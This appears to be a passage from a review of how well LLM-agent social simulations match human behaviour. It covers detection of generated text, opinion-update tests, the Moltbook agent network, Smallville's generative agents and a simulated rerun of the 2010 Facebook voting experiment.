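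Some studies compare people and software more directly by giving both the same text. GPTZero did far better than human judges on the live chats that Hager and colleagues reanalysed. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) found that two detection tools were 88% accurate on their texts, clearly better than their human judges. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024), a study of replies to offensive comments, found that people were good at recognising most of the generated replies. They did much worse than a BERT classifier only when the model generating the replies had been fine-tuned. Some human replies also confused them because they used stock phrases that sounded robotic.

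Readers can fail to recognise text from small models as well as large ones. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people and found that participants could not reliably distinguish human writing from that of any of six models, including one with only 7 billion parameters. However, news is more formal than social media, so a polished style would be less likely to reveal that a news text came from a model.

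Many differences between human and generated text are hard to see in a single example. Suppose that 20% of human replies contain an insult and only 5% of generated ones do. Someone who sees one reply and uses only this clue can be right at most 57.5% of the time, because most replies of both kinds contain no insult. A classifier can combine this clue with many other weak ones. A researcher who counts insults in 1,000 replies of each kind will find about 200 in the human replies and 50 in the generated ones.

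That fourfold difference matters for a study of online conflict even if no reader notices it. Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Llama 3 70B for simulations that aim to replicate natural interaction, because it fooled more readers than GPT-4o did. That is a good reason to choose it for a mock forum that has to convince visitors. Researchers studying polarization or abuse would find it more useful to know which model produces hostile replies about as often as people do, and Bouleimen and colleagues warn that the output of both models lacked emotionally charged conflict.

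### Do agents change their minds as people do?

Simulations of online debate usually have agents read one another's messages and then update their opinions. An agent could write comments indistinguishable from a person's and still be much easier to persuade. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how agents update their opinions, without judging their writing style, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*.

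Researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit debating forum and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned each person a set of comments that was mostly in favour, mostly against or fairly neutral.

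Six language models then simulated every participant individually. For each topic, the model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial rating, and the same three comments. It then predicted the person's final rating. This is close to an intervention test, which checks whether a simulation reacts to a change as humans did when researchers made the same change in reality.

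| Model | Average difference, human minus agent | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The first column of numbers shows whether a model's ratings were generally too high or too low. Pohl and colleagues tested this bias by randomly reversing the signs of the individual differences many times and checking how often the average came out as large as the real one. After a correction for testing six models, only Llama had a significant bias. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias, yet it missed individual ratings by an average of 0.82 points on a scale four points wide.

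A useful baseline for these errors would be an agent that always repeats the person's initial rating. Many participants did not change their minds, so such an agent would often be exactly right without simulating persuasion. The language models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by smaller amounts, and most gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. For all six models, the spread of final ratings differed significantly from that of the human ratings.

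Some models also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. After reading the comments, people in both groups lowered their support by about 0.4 points. Gemini's simulated participants lowered theirs by 0.54 points if they had seen the favourable statement and by 0.05 if they had seen the unfavourable one.

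The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with those of the people they were simulating. But the participants disagreed with each other so much that one person's ranking might not have predicted another's much better, which weakens the evidence against the models. The models' rankings were more consistent than the participants' and tended to place the same comments highly whichever person was being simulated.

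The models' performance depended heavily on being given each person's initial ratings. When Pohl and colleagues withheld these ratings and had the models predict them from the other information, all six produced too few strong opinions. Their final ratings, based on those predictions, were also significantly biased. Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect in the three models the team tested this way. These details also did little to predict how the human participants changed their minds.

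Most simulations of online debate run for many rounds, each starting from the opinions the agents reached in the one before. Even if the first round uses real survey answers, the second has to use simulated ones. Pohl and colleagues expect the errors to build up, which they call simulation drift, but they tested only one round, so they could not measure how quickly this happens.

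## A social network populated by AI agents

Moltbook is a website modelled on Reddit whose accounts belong to AI agents, programs built on language models that can take actions such as posting and voting. These agents don't follow an experimenter's script, unlike those in the studies of Reddit threads and opinion change. Since the site opened in January 2026, researchers have found that several of its population statistics resemble those of human sites, although most of the participants are machines. Moltbook can therefore help researchers judge how much a match in population statistics proves.

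To put an agent on Moltbook, a person installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on their own computer and connects to a language model. They usually also write a file describing the agent's character. A timer then starts the agent at regular intervals. Each time, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through steps such as reading the feed, commenting on a post or writing a new one. Agents post in communities called submolts, reply to each other's comments and vote posts up or down, as people do on Reddit.

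*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) is the largest analysis and covers the site's first eight months, up to 6 October. The dataset included about 4.2 million posts, 19.6 million comments and 185,000 active agents. The researchers then removed threads that spam bots had flooded, which made up 0.8% of posts but contained about half of the stored comments.

### Heavy tails, scaling and fading attention

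Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but some online posts get thousands of times as many comments as a typical one. A distribution in which such extreme values are rare but not negligible has a heavy tail. One common description is a power law, in which the probability of a value x falls as

p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

for large x. The share of posts with at least x comments then falls as x^(−(α − 1)), so a smaller exponent α means more giants. On Moltbook, α is about 2.22 for posts with more than 100 comments, which makes posts with at least 1,000 comments about 17 times as rare as those with at least 100. With the exponents of 1.7 to 1.9 that other researchers have reported for Reddit, they would be only five to eight times as rare.

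Both sites have heavy tails, but their exponents differ, so whether they match depends on which property a researcher compares. The exponents also need some caution, because a clean power law fitted the Moltbook data only during the launch period. Over the full eight months, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of comments follows a bell curve, fits better. *MoltGraph* (2026) likewise reports heavy tails in the network of agents' interactions but a very poor fit to a pure power law.

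A scaling exponent describes how one quantity grows with another. If the average number of upvotes grows as n^β, where n is the number of comments on a post, then ten times as many comments come with ten times as many upvotes when β = 1, but only about six times as many when β = 0.79.

De Marzo and colleagues also measured how quickly discussions die down. They calculated the average percentage by which a post's total comments grew in each half-hour, so a post that went from 20 comments to 21 would have grown by 5%. An earlier study of Twitter found that this growth rate falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the age of the post, so the rate at ten hours is a tenth of the rate at one hour. The fitted exponent for Moltbook is −1.23, so the rate there falls to about a seventeenth over the same period.

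| Statistic | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent, comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| Tail exponent, subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Growth of direct replies with number of comments | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with number of comments | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Decline of comment growth with a post's age | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

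De Marzo and colleagues conclude that AI agents may differ greatly from people individually and still produce collective patterns like those of human communities. The table supports this for the general shape of the patterns. But only one of the five exponents, the one for direct replies, is very close to the human value, and the human values come from older studies with their own samples and fitting methods.

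### Why upvotes lag behind comments

The clearest departure is in the upvotes. A thread with 100 times as many comments has, on average, about 38 times as many upvotes on Moltbook, against about 100 times on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all:

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes, but downvotes are only 0.31% of all votes.
- Agents might vote for well-known authors instead of good discussions, but the exponent stayed below 1 among authors with similar reputations.
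- Comments might keep arriving after the voting has stopped, but more than 98% of both arrive within a day, and comparing posts of the same age gave an even lower exponent, about 0.67.
- Arguments might generate replies without approval, but discussions with more agreement had a slightly lower exponent than contentious ones.

The site's checklist may also explain why votes are scarce. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to trace what agents had to do at each visit. Commenting was part of the routine, but for the first month upvoting was only recommended, in a separate document. This doesn't explain why the exponent is below 1, because agents equally reluctant to vote everywhere would lower the count by the same proportion in small and large threads, leaving β at 1. The site added an explicit instruction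 to upvote around 1 March, and months later the exponent was still well below 1.

The four tests do not cover repeat commenting as a possible explanation. An agent can comment many times on a post but upvote it only once, so upvotes would lag behind comments if large threads contained more repeat comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the post's author had written more than half of the comments. But people also comment repeatedly on Reddit, so this would explain the gap only if agents did it more as threads grew.

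### Statistics that separate agents from people

Other researchers measured who talks to whom and what they talk about, and found larger differences. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared Moltbook's first 40 days with published figures for human sites. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities that exist on both Moltbook and Reddit, such as philosophy and trading, over the same two weeks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with Reddit in the first half of 2008, just after Reddit let users create communities, so that both sites were at a similar stage.

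| Measure | Moltbook | Human sites | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting links that go both ways | 3.3% | 22–60% | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Threads whose author never comments in them | 91.4% | 60–70% | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Downvotes as a share of all votes | 0.6% | 10–20% | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Content from the most active 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% | Goyal and colleagues |
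| Authors active in several of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% | Goyal and colleagues |
| Topic similarity of communities that share users (chance level) | 0.43 (0.35) | 0.61 (0.34) | Di Ciocco and colleagues |

The last row concerns whether users' interests shape which communities they take part in. On Reddit, communities with many users in common also discuss similar subjects. On Moltbook, such communities are only slightly more alike than communities grouped at random. Di Ciocco and colleagues also found that the content of Moltbook's communities drifted away from their names over time, while Reddit's stayed fairly stable. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example of a travel community with no posts about travel.

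The choice of sample partly explains some of these gaps. The five communities made up a much larger share of early Moltbook than of Reddit, so an agent could more easily turn up in two of them. When Goyal and colleagues cut the Reddit sample to the same number of authors, the overlap among the most active rose to about 2.4%, still far below Moltbook's.

The link between two accounts is reciprocal if each has commented on the other. Estimates of how often this happens on Moltbook vary widely. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, gives 1.1% for the first two weeks, but had the text of only about an eighth of the comments. Missing replies make two-way exchanges look one-way, which lowers the figure. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) cites 19.7% for the first three and a half days, close to the 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues give for Twitter. However, the Twitter figure measures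 mutual follows rather than mutual comments. Most of the evidence suggests that reciprocity is unusually low on Moltbook, but how far it falls below that of human networks is uncertain.

Not all network statistics distinguish AI agents from humans. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found that Moltbook had about as many links as the trend in human networks would predict for its number of accounts. But its most connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones, and the network also had tight local clusters, a combination that is rare in human networks.

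Agents also write about subjects that have little to do with their own profiles. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each post was in meaning to its author's self-description. They set a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly matched posts and descriptions would exceed, and only 5.8% of the real pairs exceeded it. For comments, the figure was 11%.

The same data show that a population can match human statistics even when it includes individuals who could never pass as human. In the first month, 57% of posts were instructions for a token-trading scheme, written in a fixed computer format. Any reader would recognise them as machine output without judging how natural the prose sounded. The spam filter that De Marzo and colleagues used checks the comments under a post, not the post itself, so it would not generally have removed them. The heavy-tailed distribution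 of posts across communities therefore probably includes hundreds of thousands of posts that no human user would have written by hand.

### One pattern, several mechanisms

Different mechanisms can produce the same aggregate pattern, which researchers call equifinality. A heavy tail, for example, can arise because people prefer things that are already popular, or without any such preference.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) tests its claim on records of AI agents editing a shared wiki. In the paper's model, each arriving agent creates a new page with a probability of 26%, the rate in the data. Otherwise, it picks one of the latest 100 edits at random and edits the same page. Each edit puts the page back at the top of the list, which makes the next agent more likely to see it. This process alone produces a heavy tail,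 in which a few pages attract many agents. In the model, 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% in the data.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia tested whether agents preferred popular pages or merely visible ones, which the overall distribution could not reveal. The records showed what each agent could have seen before it acted, so the researchers could compare pages that were equally visible in the list. Once one of these pages had a few authors, having more made almost no difference to its chance of being chosen. But among pages with similar numbers of authors, those with more lines in the list were much more likely to attract the next agent.

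A similar model fits the names the agents gave themselves. In it, each newcomer copies parts of recent names and occasionally invents a new part. The model also describes the frequencies of human first names, although parents and language models presumably choose names for different reasons.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that, after adjusting for size, deeper discussion threads on Moltbook are narrower in almost exactly the proportion reported for Reddit and Twitter. A thread's depth is its longest chain of replies, and its width is the largest number of comments at any one level. Random branching, in which each comment attracts one reply on average, can produce this relation. Depth and width then both grow as the square root of the number of comments. On Moltbook, however, depth hardly grows at all. Its median is 3 in threads with at least 25 comments, and extra comments just make the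 thread wider. Depth multiplied by width is roughly proportional to the number of comments in both cases, so the size-adjusted relation between them looks the same.

The site's design may also partly explain why attention fades in a similar way among agents and humans. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, and on any site with a feed, newer posts tend to push older ones out of sight. De Marzo and colleagues suggest universal mechanisms shared by humans and agents, but the decay curve cannot show whether the match comes from shared habits of attention or from similar ways of displaying posts.

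The agents' activity seems to depend heavily on instructions in a text file, unlike that of human users. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. When it rewrote the checklist to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. The exact effects are uncertain because other things changed at the same time, and Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the rewrite.

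### How much a match should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the evidential weight of a match. Call a population human-like if its members decide what to do in roughly the way people do. Then

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if human-like) / P(match if not)

Suppose that 95% of human-like populations show a heavy tail, but so do 90% of other populations. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Somebody who gave a population a 50% chance of being human-like should raise that to 51.4% after seeing the heavy tail.

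The absence of a heavy tail would be more informative. Only 5% of human-like populations would lack one, compared with 10% of others, so its absence would halve the odds that a population is human-like, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%. Heavy tails are therefore a reasonable first check on a simulation. A model that lacks them probably has something wrong with it, but passing is weak evidence that a model is human-like, because almost any model would pass.

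Ten independent matching patterns, each with the same ratio of 1.06, would raise the probability from 50% to about 63%. The patterns on Moltbook are not independent, so ten matches there would raise it less. For instance, a few very active agents could produce heavy tails in several statistics at once, and the second and third tails would then add little evidence to the first.

A pattern is stronger evidence that a population is human-like if other populations rarely show it. If 95% of human-like populations had reciprocity in the normal human range but only 5% of others did, finding reciprocity in that range would raise the probability that a population is human-like from 50% to 95%. If 2% of human-like populations and 40% of others had reciprocity as low as Moltbook's, finding it that low would reduce the probability from 50% to about 5%. One large difference in how agents respond to each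 other can therefore outweigh several matching distribution tails.

Researchers cannot easily tell what share of populations without human-like behaviour would also show the pattern. They can estimate it by calculating the same statistic for deliberately crude populations, such as bots that copy at random. RANDOM-PARRY provided a similar comparison for psychiatrists reading interviews. The simulated pedestrians' matching polarization and spacing would also be stronger evidence if an obviously bad crowd model had failed to produce the same match.

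### How much of Moltbook is human?

Moltbook may have resembled human sites simply because people were behind much of its activity. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each, and that Moltbook had no way to verify whether an agent was acting autonomously. For a time, an exposed database also let people post directly as any agent. Owners can also tell an agent what to post, and they always choose its character.

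De Marzo and colleagues accept that they cannot verify that the agents acted autonomously, but argue that there was too much activity for people to have controlled each interaction. This is a good argument against humans having typed most of the 19.6 million comments. It is weaker for the tails of the activity distribution, since one person with a script can create a few extremely active accounts. Only about 12% of the registered accounts were active in their data, so the number of people behind the active ones is also unknown.

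Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by humans. An agent that posts whenever its timer wakes it should post at regular intervals, while a person's instructions would arrive irregularly. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. These figures exclude the 82% of all authors who had posted too rarely to classify.

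Regular posting is fairly good evidence of automation, but irregularity only weakly suggests human involvement. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p), so Li's method classes it as autonomous only if it posts on more than 75% of its visits. The schedule also changed during Li's two weeks. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from about four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half-hour for five more would have a coefficient of about 1.2, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

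Very active agents show the same problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study acted irregularly, with typical gaps between actions of under four minutes and often under one minute. They took this as a sign of automated bursts. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) used sub-second timestamps to identify three agents whose behaviour rules out a human operator posing as the agent, but three cases cannot show how common such agents are.

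Li's best evidence comes from a security breach that took the site offline for 44 hours. Afterwards, owners had to log every agent back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts. The difference suggests that their owners were paying closer attention, but they may only have restarted agents that then wrote their own posts.

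The time of day when agents post is similarly ambiguous. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites peaks in activity during North American and European business hours as a sign that people often trigger posts. But the peaks could also occur because OpenClaw agents run on their owners' machines, some of which may be switched on only during the working day.

Human involvement casts more doubt on the similarities between agents and humans than on most of the differences. If people wrote or prompted many of the posts, some of the human-looking patterns may come from them. Ordinary human conversation should also have raised reciprocity, but it remained low. The inequality figures are harder to interpret because some operators did not behave like ordinary users. Li found that four accounts, probably controlled by one person, produced 32% of the comments collected in the first phase of the study, almost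 all of them on a single day.

Researchers cannot check the labels from any of these methods against accounts whose operators are known. Li proposes experiments in which researchers know which agents act on human prompts. They could then calculate the tail exponents, the upvote exponent and reciprocity separately for prompted and unprompted agents, and see whether the unprompted agents' activity still resembles activity on human sites.

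## A simulated town and a simulated Facebook experiment

Researchers who build their own simulated society can change something and rerun it, whereas nobody can rerun Moltbook's first months with a different checklist. They can therefore run an intervention test, which checks whether the agents respond to a change as people did. Most have only asked whether the society looks believable. In the best-known case, a town of 25 agents, evaluators ranked the agents' answers above those of people playing the same characters. A later simulation repeated a Facebook experiment on voting. Its agents responded to the message that had worked on people, but about ten times as strongly as people had.

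### Twenty-five agents in a small town

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a cartoon town with a café, a bar, shops and a college dormitory. GPT-3.5 controlled its 25 inhabitants. Each started from a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, lives with his wife and son, and knows some of the neighbours.

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the researchers had to supply each agent's past. Their software kept a dated list, in plain English, of everything the agent did and saw. Before each decision, it scored every entry as

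score = recency + importance + relevance

with each part scaled to run from 0 to 1, and put the highest-scoring entries in the prompt. Recency fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the entry. For importance, the model rated each event from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance was the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation, the same measure that Pagan and colleagues used to compare replies.

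Two or three times a game day, the model also read an agent's 100 latest entries, proposed questions the entries could answer, and wrote down conclusions, such as that a student called Klaus was dedicated to his research. Park and colleagues call this step reflection. The model added the conclusions to the list and could use them to draw later ones. In a planning step, it drew up a schedule for the agent's day, broke it into smaller actions, and changed it when something came up.

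The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, the intention of running for mayor. After two days of game time, 12 other agents knew about the party and five of them came. Seven others knew about Sam's candidacy. The number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. The researchers checked the agents' memories to make sure they had heard the news and not made it up.

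These numbers can't be compared with human data, because nobody knows how many of 25 real villagers would hear about a party within two days. The results therefore show that news can spread among the agents, but not that it spreads as it would among people.

### Ranking the agents against people in character

To measure believability, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days. The questions covered the agents' knowledge of themselves, memories, plans, reactions to events such as a burning breakfast, and conclusions about other people. Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one agent's life and had access to its memories. For one question of each kind, the evaluator ranked five answers from most to least believable. Four answers came from different versions of the system. A crowdworker, someone paid online for a small task, wrote the fifth in the agent's voice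 after studying the same replay and memories.

The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker in character | 22.95 |
| No memories, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Under TrueSkill's standard settings, the gap between the full system and the crowdworkers means that evaluators would rank the system's answer higher nearly nine times out of ten. Every difference between conditions was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom scores as eight standard deviations, but these standard deviations measure uncertainty about the scores, which shrinks as more people vote, not how much evaluators' opinions varied.

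The experiment is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning each made the answers more believable. It is much weaker evidence that the agents behave like people, because nobody has lived the life of a Smallville character such as John Lin. The crowdworkers looked through a character's records and made up answers, and a person could do that badly. Their answers were not significantly better than those of the version without memories, which denied knowing an acquaintance, so they were a weak standard for comparison. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted the workers to represent basic competence, not the best that people could do. They rejected four of the 25 workers' sets of answers and had other workers redo them.

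The ranking also rules out indistinguishability, as GPT-4.5's win rate did in live conversation, because evaluators consistently preferred the agents' answers to the crowdworkers'.

Other faults appeared only when the researchers watched the town. Agents walked into shops after closing time and into a bathroom that somebody was already using. Several started having lunch in the bar. Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for the party, including a professional networking event, and later claimed an interest in English literature that seems to have come from other agents. Each of her responses might sound natural in an interview, but a town where agents rarely say no would be a poor place to study how people resist a rumour or a fashion.

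Researchers can check an agent against human behaviour only if it has a real counterpart, which is partly why Park and others later built agents from interviews with real people.

### How common is validation by judgement?

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers in which language-model agents interact with one another to simulate human social behaviour. Of these, 22 relied primarily on subjective assessment for validation, and 15 of the 35 used nothing else.

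Here, "subjective" covers believability ratings as well as judgments by the researchers themselves, outside experts, crowdworkers and other language models. It also covers informal claims that a result resembles something familiar, such as an echo chamber. One person classified all the papers, so someone else might have classified a few borderline cases differently, but the general picture would probably not change.

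Larooij and Törnberg are most critical of studies that ask a language model to rate how plausible its own output is, since models tend to rate their own output too favourably. They also found some progress over older simulations with rule-based agents, which often relied on informal arguments that the results were plausible. About half of the newer papers included an objective comparison with something outside the simulation.

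An objective comparison can still measure the wrong thing. A researcher studying how a new feed algorithm will affect users learns little from finding that the agents' posts are about as long as real ones. Larooij and Törnberg would have that researcher check how agents share posts, respond to what they see and form connections. They ask whether a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose, a standard that simulation researchers call operational validity.

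### Convincing agents do not make a valid simulation

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) argues that researchers often validate the agent and then draw conclusions about the society. In older simulations, programmers wrote each agent's rules by hand. If an agent didn't follow its rules, that was a bug, and nobody would have presented the fix as evidence about society. Language-model agents are newer, so papers spend a lot of space showing that they work. But evidence that an agent can remember a conversation does not show that rumours spread among such agents as they do among people.

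Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, prove that even a perfect match between individuals is not enough. In their example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices match. The first player always repeats their own first choice. If the second player cannot see that choice, they also repeat their own, and the pair succeeds half the time.

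Suppose the second player now sees the first player's choice before choosing again, and that humans copy it while simulated agents do the opposite. The success rate rises from 50% to 100% among human pairs and falls from 50% to 0% among simulated pairs. Yet every player, human or simulated, still has a 50% chance of choosing 1 in each round, so a researcher who compared individual players' choices would find no difference.

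The example is artificial, but something similar happened in the network experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues. Agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical social network whose agents become polarized. Judges find the posts believable and the pattern looks right, but the polarization might come from the feed algorithm, the prompts or who follows whom. Until the researchers know which, they cannot say whether changing the algorithm would reduce polarization on a real site.

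Believability is enough for some purposes, such as games, where it is the whole aim. Park and colleagues suggest using their agents as game characters, as partners for rehearsing difficult conversations and in early design work, but say that agents should never replace real human input in studies. Even a simulation's mistakes can be useful. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project with a university's emergency planners, who doubted the simulation's predictions but found it useful for brainstorming. When the simulated crowds behaved unrealistically, the planners remembered things they knew from experience, such as the need for wheelchair ramps in an evacuation.

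The planners could rely on an unproven simulation because they judged every idea themselves. They couldn't do the same with a prediction, such as how many more people would vote after seeing a new message. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider believability enough for brainstorming and prototypes, but not for predicting the effects of untested policies.

### Matching a response to a change

An intervention test and a comparison of baseline behavior can favor different simulations. Suppose that a reminder raises turnout among real voters from 50% to 52%. In simulation A, it raises turnout from 70% to 72%, and in simulation B from 50% to 60%. A researcher who looked only at turnout without the reminder would choose B, which matches exactly, over A, which is 20 points too high. But A reproduces the reminder's 2-point effect, while the effect in B is 10 points, five times as large as the real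 one.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tests whether this matters in practice, using interventions whose effects on people are known. It reports that the resemblance between simulated and human responses only weakly predicts how accurately a simulation estimates those effects.

Interventions can also separate explanations that fit the same data, a problem that came up with Moltbook's heavy tails. *What People Almost Did* (2026) describes two teenagers who post nothing. One drafts a post, worries about who will see it and gives up, while the other never thinks of posting. If the site hid teenagers' posts from adults, the first might start posting and the second probably would not. A simulation could reproduce both teenagers' silence and still be wrong about how they would respond to this change.

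### Rerunning the Facebook voting experiment

On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, researchers tested two messages on 61 million Facebook users. One reminded people to vote and linked to information about their polling place. The other added the faces of up to six friends who had already voted. According to *Social networks and voter turnout*, people who saw the friends were 2.08% more likely to report voting than people who saw the plain reminder, but public records for a smaller sample showed they were only 0.39% more likely to have voted. The original researchers estimated that the message with friends produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 as its influence spread through the network. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase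 in voting.

Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, reran the 2010 Facebook experiment with 20,000 agents. They took the agents' ages, jobs and other characteristics from US census data and placed the agents at random in a real network of Twitter accounts. A language model then adjusted whom each agent followed and chose its interests and close friends. Another language model gave each agent a political description, such as "moderate swing voter". Three versions of GPT-4.1 ran the agents, and the more capable versions ran those with more education and more demanding jobs.

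Each round stood for a day. Active agents saw up to five posts, which they could like or reply to, and they could follow or unfollow the posts' authors. Each agent then rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4 and decided when to log in next. On election day, the model received the agent's description and latest rating, and output 1 for voting or 0 for staying at home.

Treated agents saw a message directly above the question about voting. The plain message read "VOTE OR BE SILENCED! One ballot = one voice. Use yours." The social message added the number of users who were likely to vote and named up to six of them whom the agent followed. After a warm-up period, Shirani and Bayati ran the society with no message, with the plain message shown to everyone, and with the social message shown to everyone. In two further conditions, a message reached 20%, then 40%, then 80% of the agents. They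 repeated all five conditions five times, which took more than three million calls to the models.

In the gradual versions, the researchers could measure the direct effect by comparing agents who had seen the message with agents who had not, as in a real experiment. They measured the total effect, which includes influence that spreads between agents, by comparing a society where everyone sees the message with one where nobody does. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the spillover.

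| Result | Facebook, 2010 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Effect of the plain message | None detected | 1.2 points in total |
| Spillover for each vote gained directly | 4.7 votes | 0.4 votes |

The social message worked better than the plain one in both cases, and some of its influence spread to other users. Shirani and Bayati conclude that the simulation reproduces the qualitative pattern of the original. The plain message also had no significant direct effect in three of the five repetitions.

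But the effect sizes are badly wrong. Even the plain message's total effect in the simulation was three times as large as the direct effect of the social message on Facebook. The share of extra votes that came from spillover was also too low, at 30% (1.7 of 5.6 points) compared with about 82% on Facebook. A campaign that trusted the simulation would try to show the message to every voter itself, when it could have relied much more on friends to influence each other.

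### Why the agents responded so strongly

Shirani and Bayati note that their agents saw the message during the month before the election, while Facebook users saw it on a single day. The agents also had nothing to distract them. Shirani told Kwok (2025), in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, that a real user might see the message, then a post about a soccer game, and forget about the election. The agents had no life outside the site, which may explain the weak spillover. Shirani suggested that seeing one's wife go out to vote means more than reading a name on a list.

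Longer exposure probably explains only part of the difference. Showing everyone the social message raised intentions to vote by about 1.5 points in the early rounds and roughly 4 points by the end. The early figure is well above 0.39, although it measures intentions and includes spillover. Shirani and Bayati could test their explanation by showing the message only on the last day.

The way the simulation measures voting may matter as much. On Facebook, the social message raised reported voting about five times as much as recorded voting. An agent's vote is another answer from the model, so an agent cannot promise to vote and then fail to turn up. The simulated effect is about ten times the Facebook effect on recorded voting, but only about twice the effect on reported voting. The election-day prompt included the agent's latest stated intention, so intentions and votes were likely to agree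 whatever real voters do. Shirani and Bayati, however, take this agreement as a sign that intentions reliably predict voting.

The prompt also told agents to engage more with posts written or liked by people they followed. It gave no such instruction about voting, but the researchers had still written part of the social influence into the simulation themselves.

Different prompt wording might have produced a different effect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and changed only the layout of the agents' persona, for example from prose to a table. This shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted it by 1 point with another model. Shirani and Bayati's five repetitions varied the random events in the simulation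 and which agent got which version of GPT-4.1, but not the wording of the prompts, so they don't measure how much the result depends on wording.

### Could the model have known the result?

The Facebook experiment is famous, so GPT-4.1's training data almost certainly included descriptions of it. A simulation may reproduce a published result because the model was trained on it, a problem known as data leakage. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions can come from earlier research in the training data. Shirani and Bayati do not report checking for this.

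Disguising the experiment might not have been enough to prevent models from recognizing it. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that models can infer which events a scenario is based on even after researchers remove identifying details. In any case, the simulated social message stayed close to the original, keeping the count of voters and the list of up to six contacts.

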